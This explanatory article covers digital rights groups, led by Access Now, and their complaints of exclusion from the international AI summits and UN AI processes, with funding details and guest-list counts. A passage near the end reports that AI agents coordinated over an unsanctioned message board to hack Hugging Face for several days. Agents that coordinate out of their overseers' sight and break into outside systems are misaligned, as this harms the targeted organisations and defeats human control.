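# Access Now and digital rights groups on exclusion from AI summits and UN processes

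## Access Now, the AI summits and the UN bodies

Since November 2023, governments have met at a series of international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), and the United Nations has set up bodies to study and discuss AI. Access Now is an international digital rights group, an organisation that defends human rights where technology affects them. It and many other groups object to how these talks work, saying that technology companies have had better access than the people who live with the effects of AI. Digital rights groups are part of civil society, a term for organisations that are neither government nor business, such as charities and trade unions.

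The complaint is hard to judge without knowing who makes it and how the meetings choose their guests.

### Access Now and its coalitions

Access Now has been a non-profit corporation in California since July 2009 and has a sister association in Brussels. Its *Combined Financial Statements* (2026) list ten areas of work, among them internet shutdowns, spyware, data protection, biometrics and AI. The organisation spent $15.8 million in 2024, including $9.2 million on staff and $1.4 million on grants to other groups. It runs a 24-hour digital security helpline for activists and other civil society groups. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* calls for global AI governance frameworks that are "binding, enforceable, and rooted in human rights law", which goes well beyond what any of the summits has tried to produce.

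Access Now does much of its campaigning in coalitions. The best known is #KeepItOn, which opposes internet shutdowns and has more than 300 member organisations from 105 countries, according to *Access Now*, a profile by the internet censorship monitor OONI. In 2018 Access Now and Amnesty International launched the Toronto Declaration, on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning. In June 2026 they joined more than 200 organisations and individuals in calling for an immediate halt to the use of AI in the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Criticism of the AI summits has also been collective, starting with an open letter before the Bletchley summit in 2023.

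Access Now also hosts RightsCon, a large conference on human rights and technology. It began in San Francisco in 2011 and has taken place in most years since, including 2025 in Taipei. Anyone can propose a session through an open call. A committee, which for 2026 consisted mainly of people from rights groups and universities, assesses the proposals, and the programme has more than 450 sessions. RightsCon lists Amazon, Meta, Cisco and Discord among its past session organisers, alongside Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Access Now's complaint about the AI summits therefore concerns the terms on which companies and other groups get in, not the fact that companies attend.

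### Who pays for Access Now

About half of Access Now's revenue in 2024 came from government grants ($8.3 million of $16.8 million). The grant-by-grant list in its *Funding* shows the Swedish aid agency Sida and the foreign ministries of Denmark, the Netherlands, Germany and Finland as regular donors, along with foundations such as Ford and Open Society. The organisation refuses US government money because of the possible risk to the people it supports, as its *Our Funding, Transparency, and a Pathway to Sustainability* explains.

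Technology companies sponsor RightsCon. Meta, Netflix, Cisco and Cloudflare each gave $50,000 in total towards the 2025 edition, and Amazon gave $100,000 towards the 2023 edition. Google's and Microsoft's logos also appear on RightsCon's sponsor page. Some companies fund other work too. Meta gave $300,000 for the helpline in March 2025, and Apple gave $275,000 in programme support that July.

Access Now puts the corporate share of its funding from 2010 to 2021 at 16.65%. Its audited accounts do not show company money separately. Its 2025 grant list totals roughly $15.7 million, of which at least $900,000, or about 6%, came from identifiable technology companies. This share is approximate because the list records grants by date and a grant may cover more than one year.

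Access Now's *RightsCon Funding Policy* rules out guaranteed speaking roles or programme slots in return for sponsorship. For the 2025 edition, RightsCon (2024) offered sponsorship packages from $25,000 to $250,000, and Access Now's *RightsCon 2026 Sponsor Pack* (2025) did promise higher-level sponsors private meeting rooms and introductions to other participants. This is a mild version of the paid proximity that the groups object to elsewhere. The comparison is limited because RightsCon does not bring governments together to agree policy, and anyone may propose a session without paying.

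InfluenceWatch's critical profile, *Access Now*, points out that the group takes money from companies whose data practices it criticises, such as Facebook and Google. That funding does little to explain a campaign against corporate privilege, since it would more plausibly tempt Access Now to go easy on companies. It is better to ask whom the organisation represents, because no electorate chose it and its money comes largely from European governments and Western foundations. Access Now concedes that funds flowing from the global north to the south "can perpetuate existing power imbalances". Its donors include the foreign ministries of two summit hosts, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. In February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit, the Luminate Group gave it $50,000 for work labelled "AI Summit".

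None of this makes its factual claims about access wrong, and those can be checked against guest lists and rules. But it does mean that its statements are good evidence of what a wide network of organised groups thinks and weaker evidence of what the public wants in the "Global Majority", the groups' term for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, who are most of the world's population.

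### The summit series

There have been four AI summits so far, and a fifth is in preparation.

| Summit | Host | Date | Stated theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI |
| AI Seoul Summit | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | 21–22 May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | France, with India as co-chair | 10–11 February 2025 | AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, governance |
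| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India | Opened 16 February 2026 | "People, Planet, Progress" |
| Geneva AI Summit | Switzerland | Planned for 21–22 June 2027 | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |

The first summit, at Bletchley, was about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It is the only one of the summits with "safety" in its title, and the themes have since become much broader.

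The summit series has no secretariat, founding treaty or standing rules. One government takes over from another informally, as Switzerland's path to the 2027 summit shows. A Swiss minister, Albert Rösti, expressed interest at the Paris summit. In January 2026 the government announced that it had secured the funding and that a final decision would follow in Delhi, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). At the Delhi summit the Swiss president told the other leaders that Switzerland was ready, and Swissinfo reported at the same time that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028.

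The host of each summit pays for it and makes most of the important decisions. In August 2026 the Swiss cabinet set the strategic direction of the Geneva summit, put the environment and communications ministry in charge of preparations and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to coordinate them. The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. The cabinet also promised that sponsors' money would not influence the agenda or the political outcomes (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The promise is useful, but no rule of the summit series required it or would bind the next host to repeat it.

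The same freedom extends to the guest list. Before Bletchley, the British government announced a limit of around 100 participants because, according to its *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the summit needed "a small and focused discussion". It offered everyone else a ministerial roundtable with civil society groups, public question-and-answer sessions on social media, and four official events. Its partners for those events were three scholarly or research institutions (the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute) and techUK, the technology industry's trade association. No rights group or trade union was a partner. The government published the list of confirmed attendees on its website on 31 October, the day before the summit opened, which left no time for anyone who noticed an omission to act on it.

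Hosts also set the agenda, which can matter as much as the invitations. The British government limited the formal scope of the Bletchley Park summit to the misuse of advanced models, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and the loss of human control over them. It left misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation to other international processes and national policy. There was a reasonable case for this, since the Council of Europe and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) were already working on wider harms and a two-day meeting cannot cover everything. But it put much of digital rights groups' expertise outside the formal scope, which made their presence seem less necessary. Participants raised the excluded subjects anyway. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records calls to tackle current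 harms with the same energy as frontier risks.

In an early round of consultation, Switzerland held an invitation-only roundtable on 1 April 2026 and issued an open call for written submissions, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. A series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" is to follow, and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes them as open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. The Swiss government will decide how much these events influence the summit.

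### The UN bodies

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-Level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 as a temporary group of experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its final report, published in September 2024, recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue.

The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, created both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They assess the research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects but do not prescribe policy.

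The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting where governments and others discuss how to govern AI but do not negotiate binding rules. The first, in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

Unlike a summit, a UN process of this kind has a mandate from member states, set out in a public text that the host of a meeting cannot rewrite. The UN also often calls for written input, which leaves a public record of who asked for what. It also accredits organisations, so their access does not depend wholly on a host's invitation. The main form of accreditation is consultative status with the Economic and Social Council, one of the UN's principal organs. This status lets a group attend public meetings and speak on the record, but not vote.

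However, applications for accreditation go through the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations, which consists of 19 member states. Access Now applied in 2013, and the committee deferred its application four times. The group appeared before the committee twice and answered 18 written questions before receiving special consultative status in July 2016. Access Now's *Strengthening our engagement at the U.N* recounts that the committee blocked 35 of 37 other organisations on the day it approved Access Now. The International Service for Human Rights, which helps activists use the UN system, reported in ISHR (2022) that the full Council had overruled the committee and admitted nine organisations, one of them after 15 years of deferrals. A UN process therefore gives civil society firmer rights than a summit does, but it also gives hostile governments regular opportunities to obstruct groups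 they dislike. Groups can also take part in some UN work without accreditation, as Access Now did before 2016 when it submitted briefs to the Human Rights Council and spoke at a UN forum on business.

Some governments share activists' concern about who takes part in UN processes. At the first Global Dialogue, Swiss minister Rösti, speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition of about forty countries, called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026), meaning one in which companies, civil society, academics and technical experts take part alongside governments. He added that the UN should set an example in its own practices. His call for openness does not prove that the UN had shut anyone out, and Access Now itself delivered an oral statement at the Dialogue the next day.

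### What "exclusion" can mean

A group that has just addressed a UN meeting can still say, without contradicting itself, that the process excludes it. People use "exclusion" for four different situations, which require different evidence and have different remedies.

The simplest form of exclusion is not being invited. You can usually tell from the guest list whether this happened, but it is harder to tell whether it was unfair, because a limit of 100 places shuts out nearly every company in the world as well as nearly every charity. Fairness depends on how the host divided the places among those it admitted.

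A group may also attend a summit but have no access to the sessions where decisions are made, so a full guest list is misleading without a record of who attended each session. Bletchley only partly fits this pattern. The first day consisted of open discussions across sectors. On the second, some civil society representatives were present when world leaders and leading AI developers met, but the plan agreed that day for testing new models before release was between governments and companies.

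Other groups speak but have no influence on the outcome. Digital rights groups ask for "meaningful participation", meaning an effect on agendas and results, beyond attendance or a speaking slot. Speaking without influence is the hardest form of exclusion to demonstrate. If a group's proposals are missing from the final text, governments may have ignored them or may have considered them and disagreed, so the omission alone does not prove exclusion. A pattern would be stronger evidence, for instance if companies' requests regularly appeared in the final texts and those of rights groups did not.

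Lastly, inviting more people does not help those who cannot come because they lack the money or a visa, or because the journey would put them in danger. RightsCon tries to reduce the cost by waiving ticket fees for 90% of participants and paying for travel, though it cannot fund everyone who applies. The 2026 edition, in Zambia, fell through days before it was due to open. In Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026), the organisers blame Chinese pressure on the Zambian government over the presence of Taiwanese participants.

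## What the groups' letters and statements say about the summits

Rights groups, trade unions and other campaigners have issued statements on all four AI summits, usually within days of the event. They complained about access every time, but their complaint about the agenda changed because the summits moved from safety towards investment and innovation.

### Bletchley

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners published an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions. In *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, Adam Cantwell-Corn names Access Now among the signatories, along with Amnesty International,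 Privacy International, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and several international union confederations. People associated with the Alan Turing Institute also signed, although the institute was a government partner for the official pre-summit events.

The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. They said the government's involvement of civil society was "selective and limited". They also objected that the summit concentrated on remote risks from systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules, while employers, lenders and police forces were already using AI in ways that hurt people.

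The signatories mainly asked for those communities to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table". A host would struggle to act on this because they did not say how many places they wanted or who should choose the representatives, and the government could have changed little in two days. They wrote before the government published its list of attendees, so they presumably relied on what they had heard about invitations.

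Some civil society participants who did get in made a similar case. Seven organisations and five individual experts signed the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), which the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, published. The signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws against the harm AI already causes and to pass new ones that would require independent testing, give people a means of redress and let regulators impose sanctions. They admitted that they were "a limited few" who could not speak for all the communities AI affects, and they asked governments to include more people from outside the global north.

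The phrase "closed door" overstated the exclusion of some of the letter's signatories. The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the technology industry, signed both texts, and its executive director, Amba Kak, was invited to speak on the second day of the summit. She challenged the summit's premises in front of the people running it, asking "safety for whom?" and arguing that nobody should release an AI system widely without showing that they had dealt with its risks. Her presence did not resolve the letter's main complaint, which was about workers and affected communities rather than policy researchers.

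### Seoul

Access Now appears to have issued no statement on the Seoul summit of May 2024. The main criticism came from six South Korean groups, including the digital rights group Jinbonet, the watchdog People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, and Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers. The six groups published Minbyun's *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024) the day before the summit opened.

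The Korean groups welcomed the idea of an international discussion of AI's risks but disliked the way their government ran it. They said the official website did not properly explain how the summit would work or which groups would take part, and that the organisers had not invited civil society groups critical of the government's AI policies. In the Korean text, they wrote that excluding civil society had damaged the summit's stated value of inclusion "from the start". The English version is milder, using the word "inadvertently".

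This charge is more serious than the one about Bletchley, where the host could say that space was short, because it implies that the government left out critics for their opinions. But the groups gave no evidence of motive, and inviting few organisations of any kind would have had the same result.

The groups asked for binding international rules and for a South Korean law with real penalties. They also wanted governments to discuss AI in a forum open to all countries on equal terms, instead of "an elite club of a few developed countries". Such a forum would be closer to the UN than to the summits.

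### Paris

Before the Paris summit in February 2025, another coalition turned the general demand for a seat into three procedures. Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI governance* sets them out:

- Organisers should publish how they select civil society representatives, and open the process to less established groups.
- Public bodies should have a duty to respond to contributions and to report what they did with them.
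- Governments and others should fund civil society groups that cannot afford to take part.

The duty to respond is the most useful of these, because it would show whether a government had rejected a proposal or ignored it.

The coalition described itself as more than 40 civil society organisations, but about a dozen of the 43 names on its list are university academics. The list does not include Access Now, and only two of the organisations on it, Paradigm Initiative in Nigeria and Data Privacy Brasil, clearly come from the Global Majority.

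Damini Satija, who directs Amnesty International's technology programme and attended on both days, called the participation of civil society and human rights activists in the main programme "wholly inadequate". Amnesty International also said the organisers failed to support activists and community representatives who needed visas to enter France.

Access Now's post-summit press release, *AI Action Summit*, credits the French government with convening the meeting at a crucial time. It calls the final declaration well-intentioned but "devoid of tangible action". The group welcomed Current AI, a funding initiative launched at the summit to build AI in the public interest, and asked it to support digital rights movements. Access Now is part of these movements, so it had some financial interest in the request.

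Access Now acknowledged that it and some of its partners, particularly those in the EU, had attended the main summit. It regretted that the organisers had invited few civil society organisations, especially from the Global Majority. It also said that the summit "seemingly prioritized platforming representatives from tech companies". "Seemingly" is appropriate, because the press release gives no count of speakers. Still, Access Now was complaining mainly on behalf of others, and since it had attended, it had less reason to exaggerate how hard it was to get in.

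It also complained that the Coalition for Sustainable AI, another product of the summit, was non-binding and unfunded. It argued that the summit fell below the standard governments had already agreed to at the UN General Assembly, that human rights law applies throughout the life of an AI system.

ARTICLE 19's *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* (2025) makes a similar complaint about industry voices, and blames cost and "opaque invitation processes" for keeping civil society out. It adds that the summit concentrated on private uses of AI and paid too little attention to its use in welfare offices, border agencies and police forces, where some of the most serious harms occur, often to people with little political power.

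### New Delhi

Amnesty International was harshest about the New Delhi summit of February 2026. Erika Guevara Rosas, a senior director, said that strong engagement with civil society and affected communities had been "woefully absent from the start". In Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices*, she also called the whole series of summits "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at producing binding protection for rights. Amnesty had investigated facial recognition in Hyderabad and an automated welfare system in the state of Telangana, and found that the welfare system cut thousands of people off from benefits. She accused the summit of glossing over such cases while world leaders praised India's technical progress.

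Access Now ran a 55-minute session on AI and cybersecurity in the official programme on 20 February with Global Partners Digital, another rights group. The announced panel included Denmark's technology ambassador, an OECD analyst and a vice president of the messaging service Signal. The evening before, Access Now hosted a discussion away from the summit venue with AI Now and the Aapti Institute, and advertised it as a chance to hear "what is being left unsaid in official rooms". The speakers were a member of the European Parliament who helped write the EU's AI Act, the journalist Karen Hao, and an editor of the Indian news site The Wire.

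Access Now had an official session, which suggests that civil society was not completely absent. This is more consistent with Amnesty's narrower point about engagement on rights. The session covered privacy and encryption, but its announced theme was security, and the broader discussion of AI and power took place elsewhere. It is unclear whether the organisers would have refused a session on surveillance in India or whether Access Now chose not to propose one.

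### How much weight the statements can bear

The statements record the groups' demands and are also good first-hand evidence of particular events. The Korean groups, for example, knew whether they had received an invitation, and Access Now knew which of its partners were in Paris.

The letters and statements are much weaker evidence of how common those experiences were. Amnesty did not say how many people lacked visa support. None of the groups reported how many organisations asked for a place and did not get one, or compared that figure with the number of companies turned away. A group with a complaint also has more reason to publish than one that was satisfied with its invitation.

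Similar complaints about four different hosts carry some weight, particularly because the Korean groups were not among those that wrote about Bletchley and Paris. But Amnesty, ARTICLE 19, Access Now and Connected by Data each signed or published more than one of these texts, so the statements are not fully independent.

### The human rights argument for a seat

The groups base their case for inclusion on international law as well as on fairness between interest groups. The legal argument begins with the Toronto Declaration of 2018. Companies and others were then producing many voluntary codes of AI ethics, which Access Now considered toothless. The declaration instead relied on the right to equality and non-discrimination, which already binds states. On this view, governments have a duty to apply existing principles to AI and do not need to invent new ones.

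A company can withdraw a voluntary promise whenever it likes, and people harmed cannot enforce it in court. A week before the Paris summit, Google revised the guidelines that had kept its AI out of weapons and surveillance, which gave Access Now a recent example.

Access Now's 2024 essay *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* extends the argument to binding law. The group complained that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty contain so many exemptions that they fail to protect the people most at risk. For example, the Act excuses police and migration authorities from some transparency duties. Access Now attributed the exemptions partly to industry lobbying. If exemptions tend to affect people who were absent when negotiators wrote them, those people and the groups that work with them should take part "from the outset".

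In the essay, Access Now also wanted governments to define and ban the uses of AI that cannot comply with human rights law, and named biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing as candidates. This demand had some support at the UN. ARTICLE 19's *AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development* records that the General Assembly had called on states to "refrain from or cease" using systems that are impossible to operate in line with that law. The Assembly had not said which systems these were. Access Now also wanted UN agencies to carry out human rights due diligence when they buy or adopt new technology, which means continually checking for harm and taking steps to prevent and remedy it.

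The groups make a strong case that governments should protect people from AI, but a less complete one about who should take part in the summits. Human rights law mainly binds states, and the UN principles on business and human rights that Access Now wants companies to follow are voluntary. An elected government can also say that it already represents the people affected, though that claim is weak for migrants, who usually cannot vote in the country whose systems assess them, and for people in countries that a summit leaves out. The right of affected people to be heard also does not by itself justify a seat for an international organisation that speaks about them.

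### Does frontier risk distract from present harm?

The groups have often argued about which AI risks deserve attention as well as who should participate. In the 2024 essay, Access Now wrote that "fear-mongering over science fiction risks that will never materialize" was diverting attention from surveillance, online abuse and other present harms. It partly blamed organisations close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Access Now considered their approach "fundamentally misaligned with human rights".

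This combines a forecast about the risks with a claim about attention, and either could be right without the other. Even if the danger is real, discussing it can take attention away from other subjects.

Bletchley offers some support for the claim about attention, since the British government left bias and discrimination outside the formal scope. Some safety advocates wanted later summits to stay equally narrow. Before Seoul, the European think tank ICFG's *AI Summit South Korea briefing* asked participants to keep the summits focused on catastrophic risks. Afterwards, the US think tank CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* found some merit in the criticism that extra topics had diluted the event. Civil society places were also scarce, and one at Bletchley went to the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from powerful technologies.

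However, Paris is a fairly good test of the claim. Safety lost its central place there, but present harms did not replace it, which may have disappointed the critics of frontier risk. ARTICLE 19 had signed the letter against Bletchley's agenda, but it compared Paris unfavourably with the Bletchley declaration, which had warned of "significant risks". It found little talk of potential risks at Paris and investment announcements everywhere. Commercial and national competition seems to have drawn more attention away from human rights than worry about catastrophe did.

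AI safety groups have mostly not answered the charge directly. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence signed by many AI scientists, asks for extinction risk to be a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks". Its examples are pandemics and nuclear war, so it will not reassure people worried about welfare algorithms. The groups' actions are a better reply, since some have joined statements by critics of the summits. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, signed the Bletchley communiqué, which called for action on present harms. PauseIA, a French group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, joined the coalition letter before Paris.

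In September 2025 AI researchers and public figures called for an international agreement on limits that no AI system may cross. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, reports in *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’* (2025) that it signed the call, as did Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief.

Access Now's forecast was undercut in 2026, when AI agents broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a several-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". The attack was far from a catastrophe for humanity, and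 Access Now had not specified which risks it regarded as science fiction. But cyber attacks and loss of human control were the core of the Bletchley agenda, and by the summer of 2026 both had happened together.

Nolan (2026) reported that more than 1,200 AI workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta had asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary.

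Several rights advocates then addressed frontier risk. On 14 September 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote that company self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient" for existing harms or for autonomous models that might get around human safeguards, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). The same day, the US digital rights group Fight for the Future advised people to distrust the industry's leaders but believe them about the danger. Its director, Evan Greer, also warned in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) against rules that would entrench the largest companies or undermine open-source models.

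Two weeks later, on 29 September, a coalition demanded an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI. It had more than 60 members, according to the title of Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) names the Nigerian group and other members of IFEX, a network of free-expression organisations, among the signatories. The text links to a statement on AI in warfare on Access Now's website, but the link does not show that Access Now signed or supports the call.

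The coalition wants the moratorium to last until governments and companies meet five conditions. These include independent certification with reliable means of shutting a system down, a ban on capabilities that nobody can control, and disclosure of what companies spend on safety. Companies would also have to carry out human rights and environmental due diligence, with criminal liability for executives. Safety groups have long made some of these demands, and others come from human rights campaigns. The signatories treat mass fraud, surveillance, lost entry-level jobs and a possible threat to humanity's existence as parts of the same problem.

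In its own 2026 statements, Access Now put more emphasis on present uses of AI and on who holds power. In a joint text on AI in warfare, Access Now and its allies told companies that train or license "frontier" models to make sure their products do not contribute to harm. At the UN's Global Dialogue in July, Access Now called AI "a governable technology" and criticised the handful of companies that put acceleration above everything else.

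The groups therefore no longer agree on how seriously to take frontier risk, but they still agree that the companies building the technology should not decide how much danger other people must accept. The change also weakens one of the reasons a host could give in 2023 for leaving rights groups out, that they had little to contribute to a meeting about frontier AI. The UN's human rights chief and dozens of civil society groups and experts now treat the control of frontier models as a human rights issue.

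## What guest lists and access decisions show

The groups' statements describe who felt left out of the summits. Readers can check part of that complaint by counting the guests on official lists, although the result depends a good deal on what they count as civil society.

### Counting the official lists

The UK government listed 120 countries and organisations as attending the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 50 for the next summit. Neither list gives the number of people each country or organisation sent. The last two rows of the table are subsets of the first row.

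| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 9 |
| Industry and related bodies | 40 | 18 |
| Governments | 27 (without the UK) | 20 |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 3 |
| Rights groups, strict count | 3 | 0 |
| Rights groups, wider count | 6 | 1 |

Bletchley's official guest list has more entries for academia and civil society combined than for industry. But 17 of those 46 entries are universities or centres within them, and Oxford has three entries. Others are think tanks, national academies and funders, and one is a British government research agency.

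Only three of the 46 (7%) are mainly rights advocates: the AI Now Institute; the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI; and the Center for Democracy and Technology. A wider count of six (13%) adds the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society; the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser; and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The African Commission is a doubtful inclusion because African states created it.

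UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* counts 34 technology companies among the 40 industry entries, half of which were headquartered in the United States. There were therefore about 11 technology companies for each rights group on the strict count, and nearly six on the wider one.

AI safety organisations had no such advantage. Four of the 46 work mainly on catastrophic risks: the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Future of Life Institute. Adding the Centre for the Governance of AI, Concordia AI and the funder Open Philanthropy makes seven. These groups only slightly outnumbered the rights groups, even though the summit was about the safety of frontier AI.

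The main complaint in the open letter before the Bletchley summit was the exclusion of workers and affected communities, and the summit's guest list supports the letter most clearly on this point. Neither that list nor the Seoul list includes a trade union.

The totals also depend on how officials sorted the organisations. They listed the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, under academia and civil society at Bletchley but under industry at Seoul. Bletchley's industry list includes EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the Omidyar Group, which combines philanthropy with investment. Moving those two to civil society would change the Bletchley totals from 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 industry ones to 48 and 38. Moving the Technology Innovation Institute and Cohere for AI, the research arm of an AI company, to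 industry instead would make them 44 and 42. None of these changes affects the number of rights groups, so that count is a better test of the complaint, although deciding which groups to include takes some judgement.

Seoul was worse for civil society on all of these measures. The number of academic and civil society bodies fell by about 80% between the two summits, compared with 55% for industry. Only the Ada Lovelace Institute clearly passes the wider test, though Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that involves the public in testing AI systems, arguably does too. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* (2024), the institute's Matt Davies said that Bletchley's shortage of civil society groups had "not necessarily been remedied this time around". His institute had a place at both summits, so he was not complaining about its own treatment.

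The Seoul list also supports the complaint of the South Korean groups that protested before the summit, though it cannot show the government's motive. It includes four South Korean companies (LG AI Research, Naver, Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom) and two South Korean universities, but no South Korean civil society group.

Access Now is on neither list, and it is unclear whether the group asked for a place. France and India appear not to have published comparable lists, so outsiders cannot make the same check for Paris or New Delhi.

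### Bletchley's defence of a small summit

Before the Bletchley summit, Matt Clifford, who helped to plan it for the British government, defended the limit of about 100 places. He wrote that the venue was small and that the limit meant "very tough decisions about invitations". Many start-ups and investors had also wanted to come. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*, Clifford said the only companies invited would be those "building the most powerful models", and that the purpose was to scrutinise them.

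A government that wants developers to accept testing of their models has to talk to them, and a rights group cannot agree to that testing on a company's behalf. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that companies attended at all.

But the final list does not fit Clifford's rule. It includes the business software company Salesforce, the cybersecurity firms Darktrace and Trail of Bits, and the defence company Helsing, none of which was building the most powerful models. The organisers may have had good reasons to invite them, such as their knowledge of how customers use AI or how attackers exploit it. But rights groups and unions also know things about the use of AI that developers do not. The organisers had to choose because space was limited, but that does not explain why they gave so many places to companies outside their own stated rule.

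### Who got into which sessions

Invited guests did not have equal access to every part of a summit. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) write in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that hosts had consistently reserved the second day for closed-door talks between governments and industry, with very few people from civil society present. Kak herself spoke on the second day at Bletchley, but one or two invited critics are easily outnumbered and have little say over the agenda.

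The Paris summit gave other groups a larger part in the preparations. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the French organisers set up a steering committee and working groups that included civil society. These bodies varied in influence, and the organisers restricted entry to the main summit, so a group could contribute for months and still miss the event where leaders presented the results. This makes Access Now's complaint about the few civil society invitations to the main summit more plausible, but a count of guests would understate the groups' involvement.

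Entry was much easier at New Delhi, the first of the summits open to people without an invitation. The summit recorded 600,000 participants, compared with over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley, according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026). The Indian government also set up working groups and put sessions run by civil society on the official programme.

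Hickok and colleagues report that the organisers did not let civil society attend on the day of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were there. Two of these writers work for the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies as well as rights groups, so the complaint does not come only from the companies' opponents.

Jeni Tennison gives a different account of the restriction in the Deccan Herald (2026). Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, the organisation that coordinated the open letter before Bletchley, writes that "most attendees" could not enter the main programme that day. If she is right, the organisers did not single out civil society. Security around so many leaders might justify a general restriction. The effect was still unequal, because the heads of the large AI companies were inside and appeared on stage with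 the prime minister.

The figure of 600,000 is weak evidence of influence. Tennison writes that the organisers brought in students to raise the numbers. Alanoca and Okolo report that the summit's only all-women panel, which discussed the exclusion of civil society, was held in a distant room as the last session of the last day. The summit was meant to give the global south a larger voice, but it overlapped with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which made it harder for many people in Asia and the Middle East to attend.

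### Dublin

Ireland's one-day International AI Summit on 14 October 2026, though outside the series, is a useful comparison because the host planned for about 1,500 guests and so could not cite a lack of space. Attendance was by invitation, and the government had not published the guest list a few days before the event.

Carolan (2026), in *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*, counted the speaking slots on the official agenda. Executives of companies or business groups had 37 of the 45, or 82%. Politicians and European commissioners had seven, and a trade unionist had one. No speakers came from civil society organisations or universities. A health panel consisted of three large pharmaceutical companies and an Irish biotechnology firm, with no patient group or health authority.

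Carolan wrote before the event, so the figures describe the plan, not who finally spoke. They are still stronger evidence of preferential access than anything in the Bletchley list, which at least had 46 names under academia and civil society. At the time, Ireland was chairing the final EU negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend European digital rules, including the data protection law. Several of the companies on stage had a direct interest in the outcome.

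The only trade unionist on the programme was a late addition. Irish unions had complained publicly in July that workers had no representative, even on the panel about AI in the workplace. The organisers then gave the Communications Workers' Union half of a ten-minute slot shared with an employers' group. Public criticism can evidently get an excluded group onto a programme, but only in a small role. The union also helped organise a two-day counter-summit, whose participants included ARTICLE 19 and Oxfam.

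### Did closed summits achieve more?

Hosts can argue that small meetings get more done, which is a better case for exclusivity than the size of the building. Tennison, a critic of Bletchley, partly agrees. She calls Bletchley "undoubtedly an exclusive affair" but also considers it the closest the series has come to concrete government commitments with real requirements for technology companies. She adds that it brought AI's advocates face to face with their critics, and that the few civil society organisations present visibly influenced the chair's summary.

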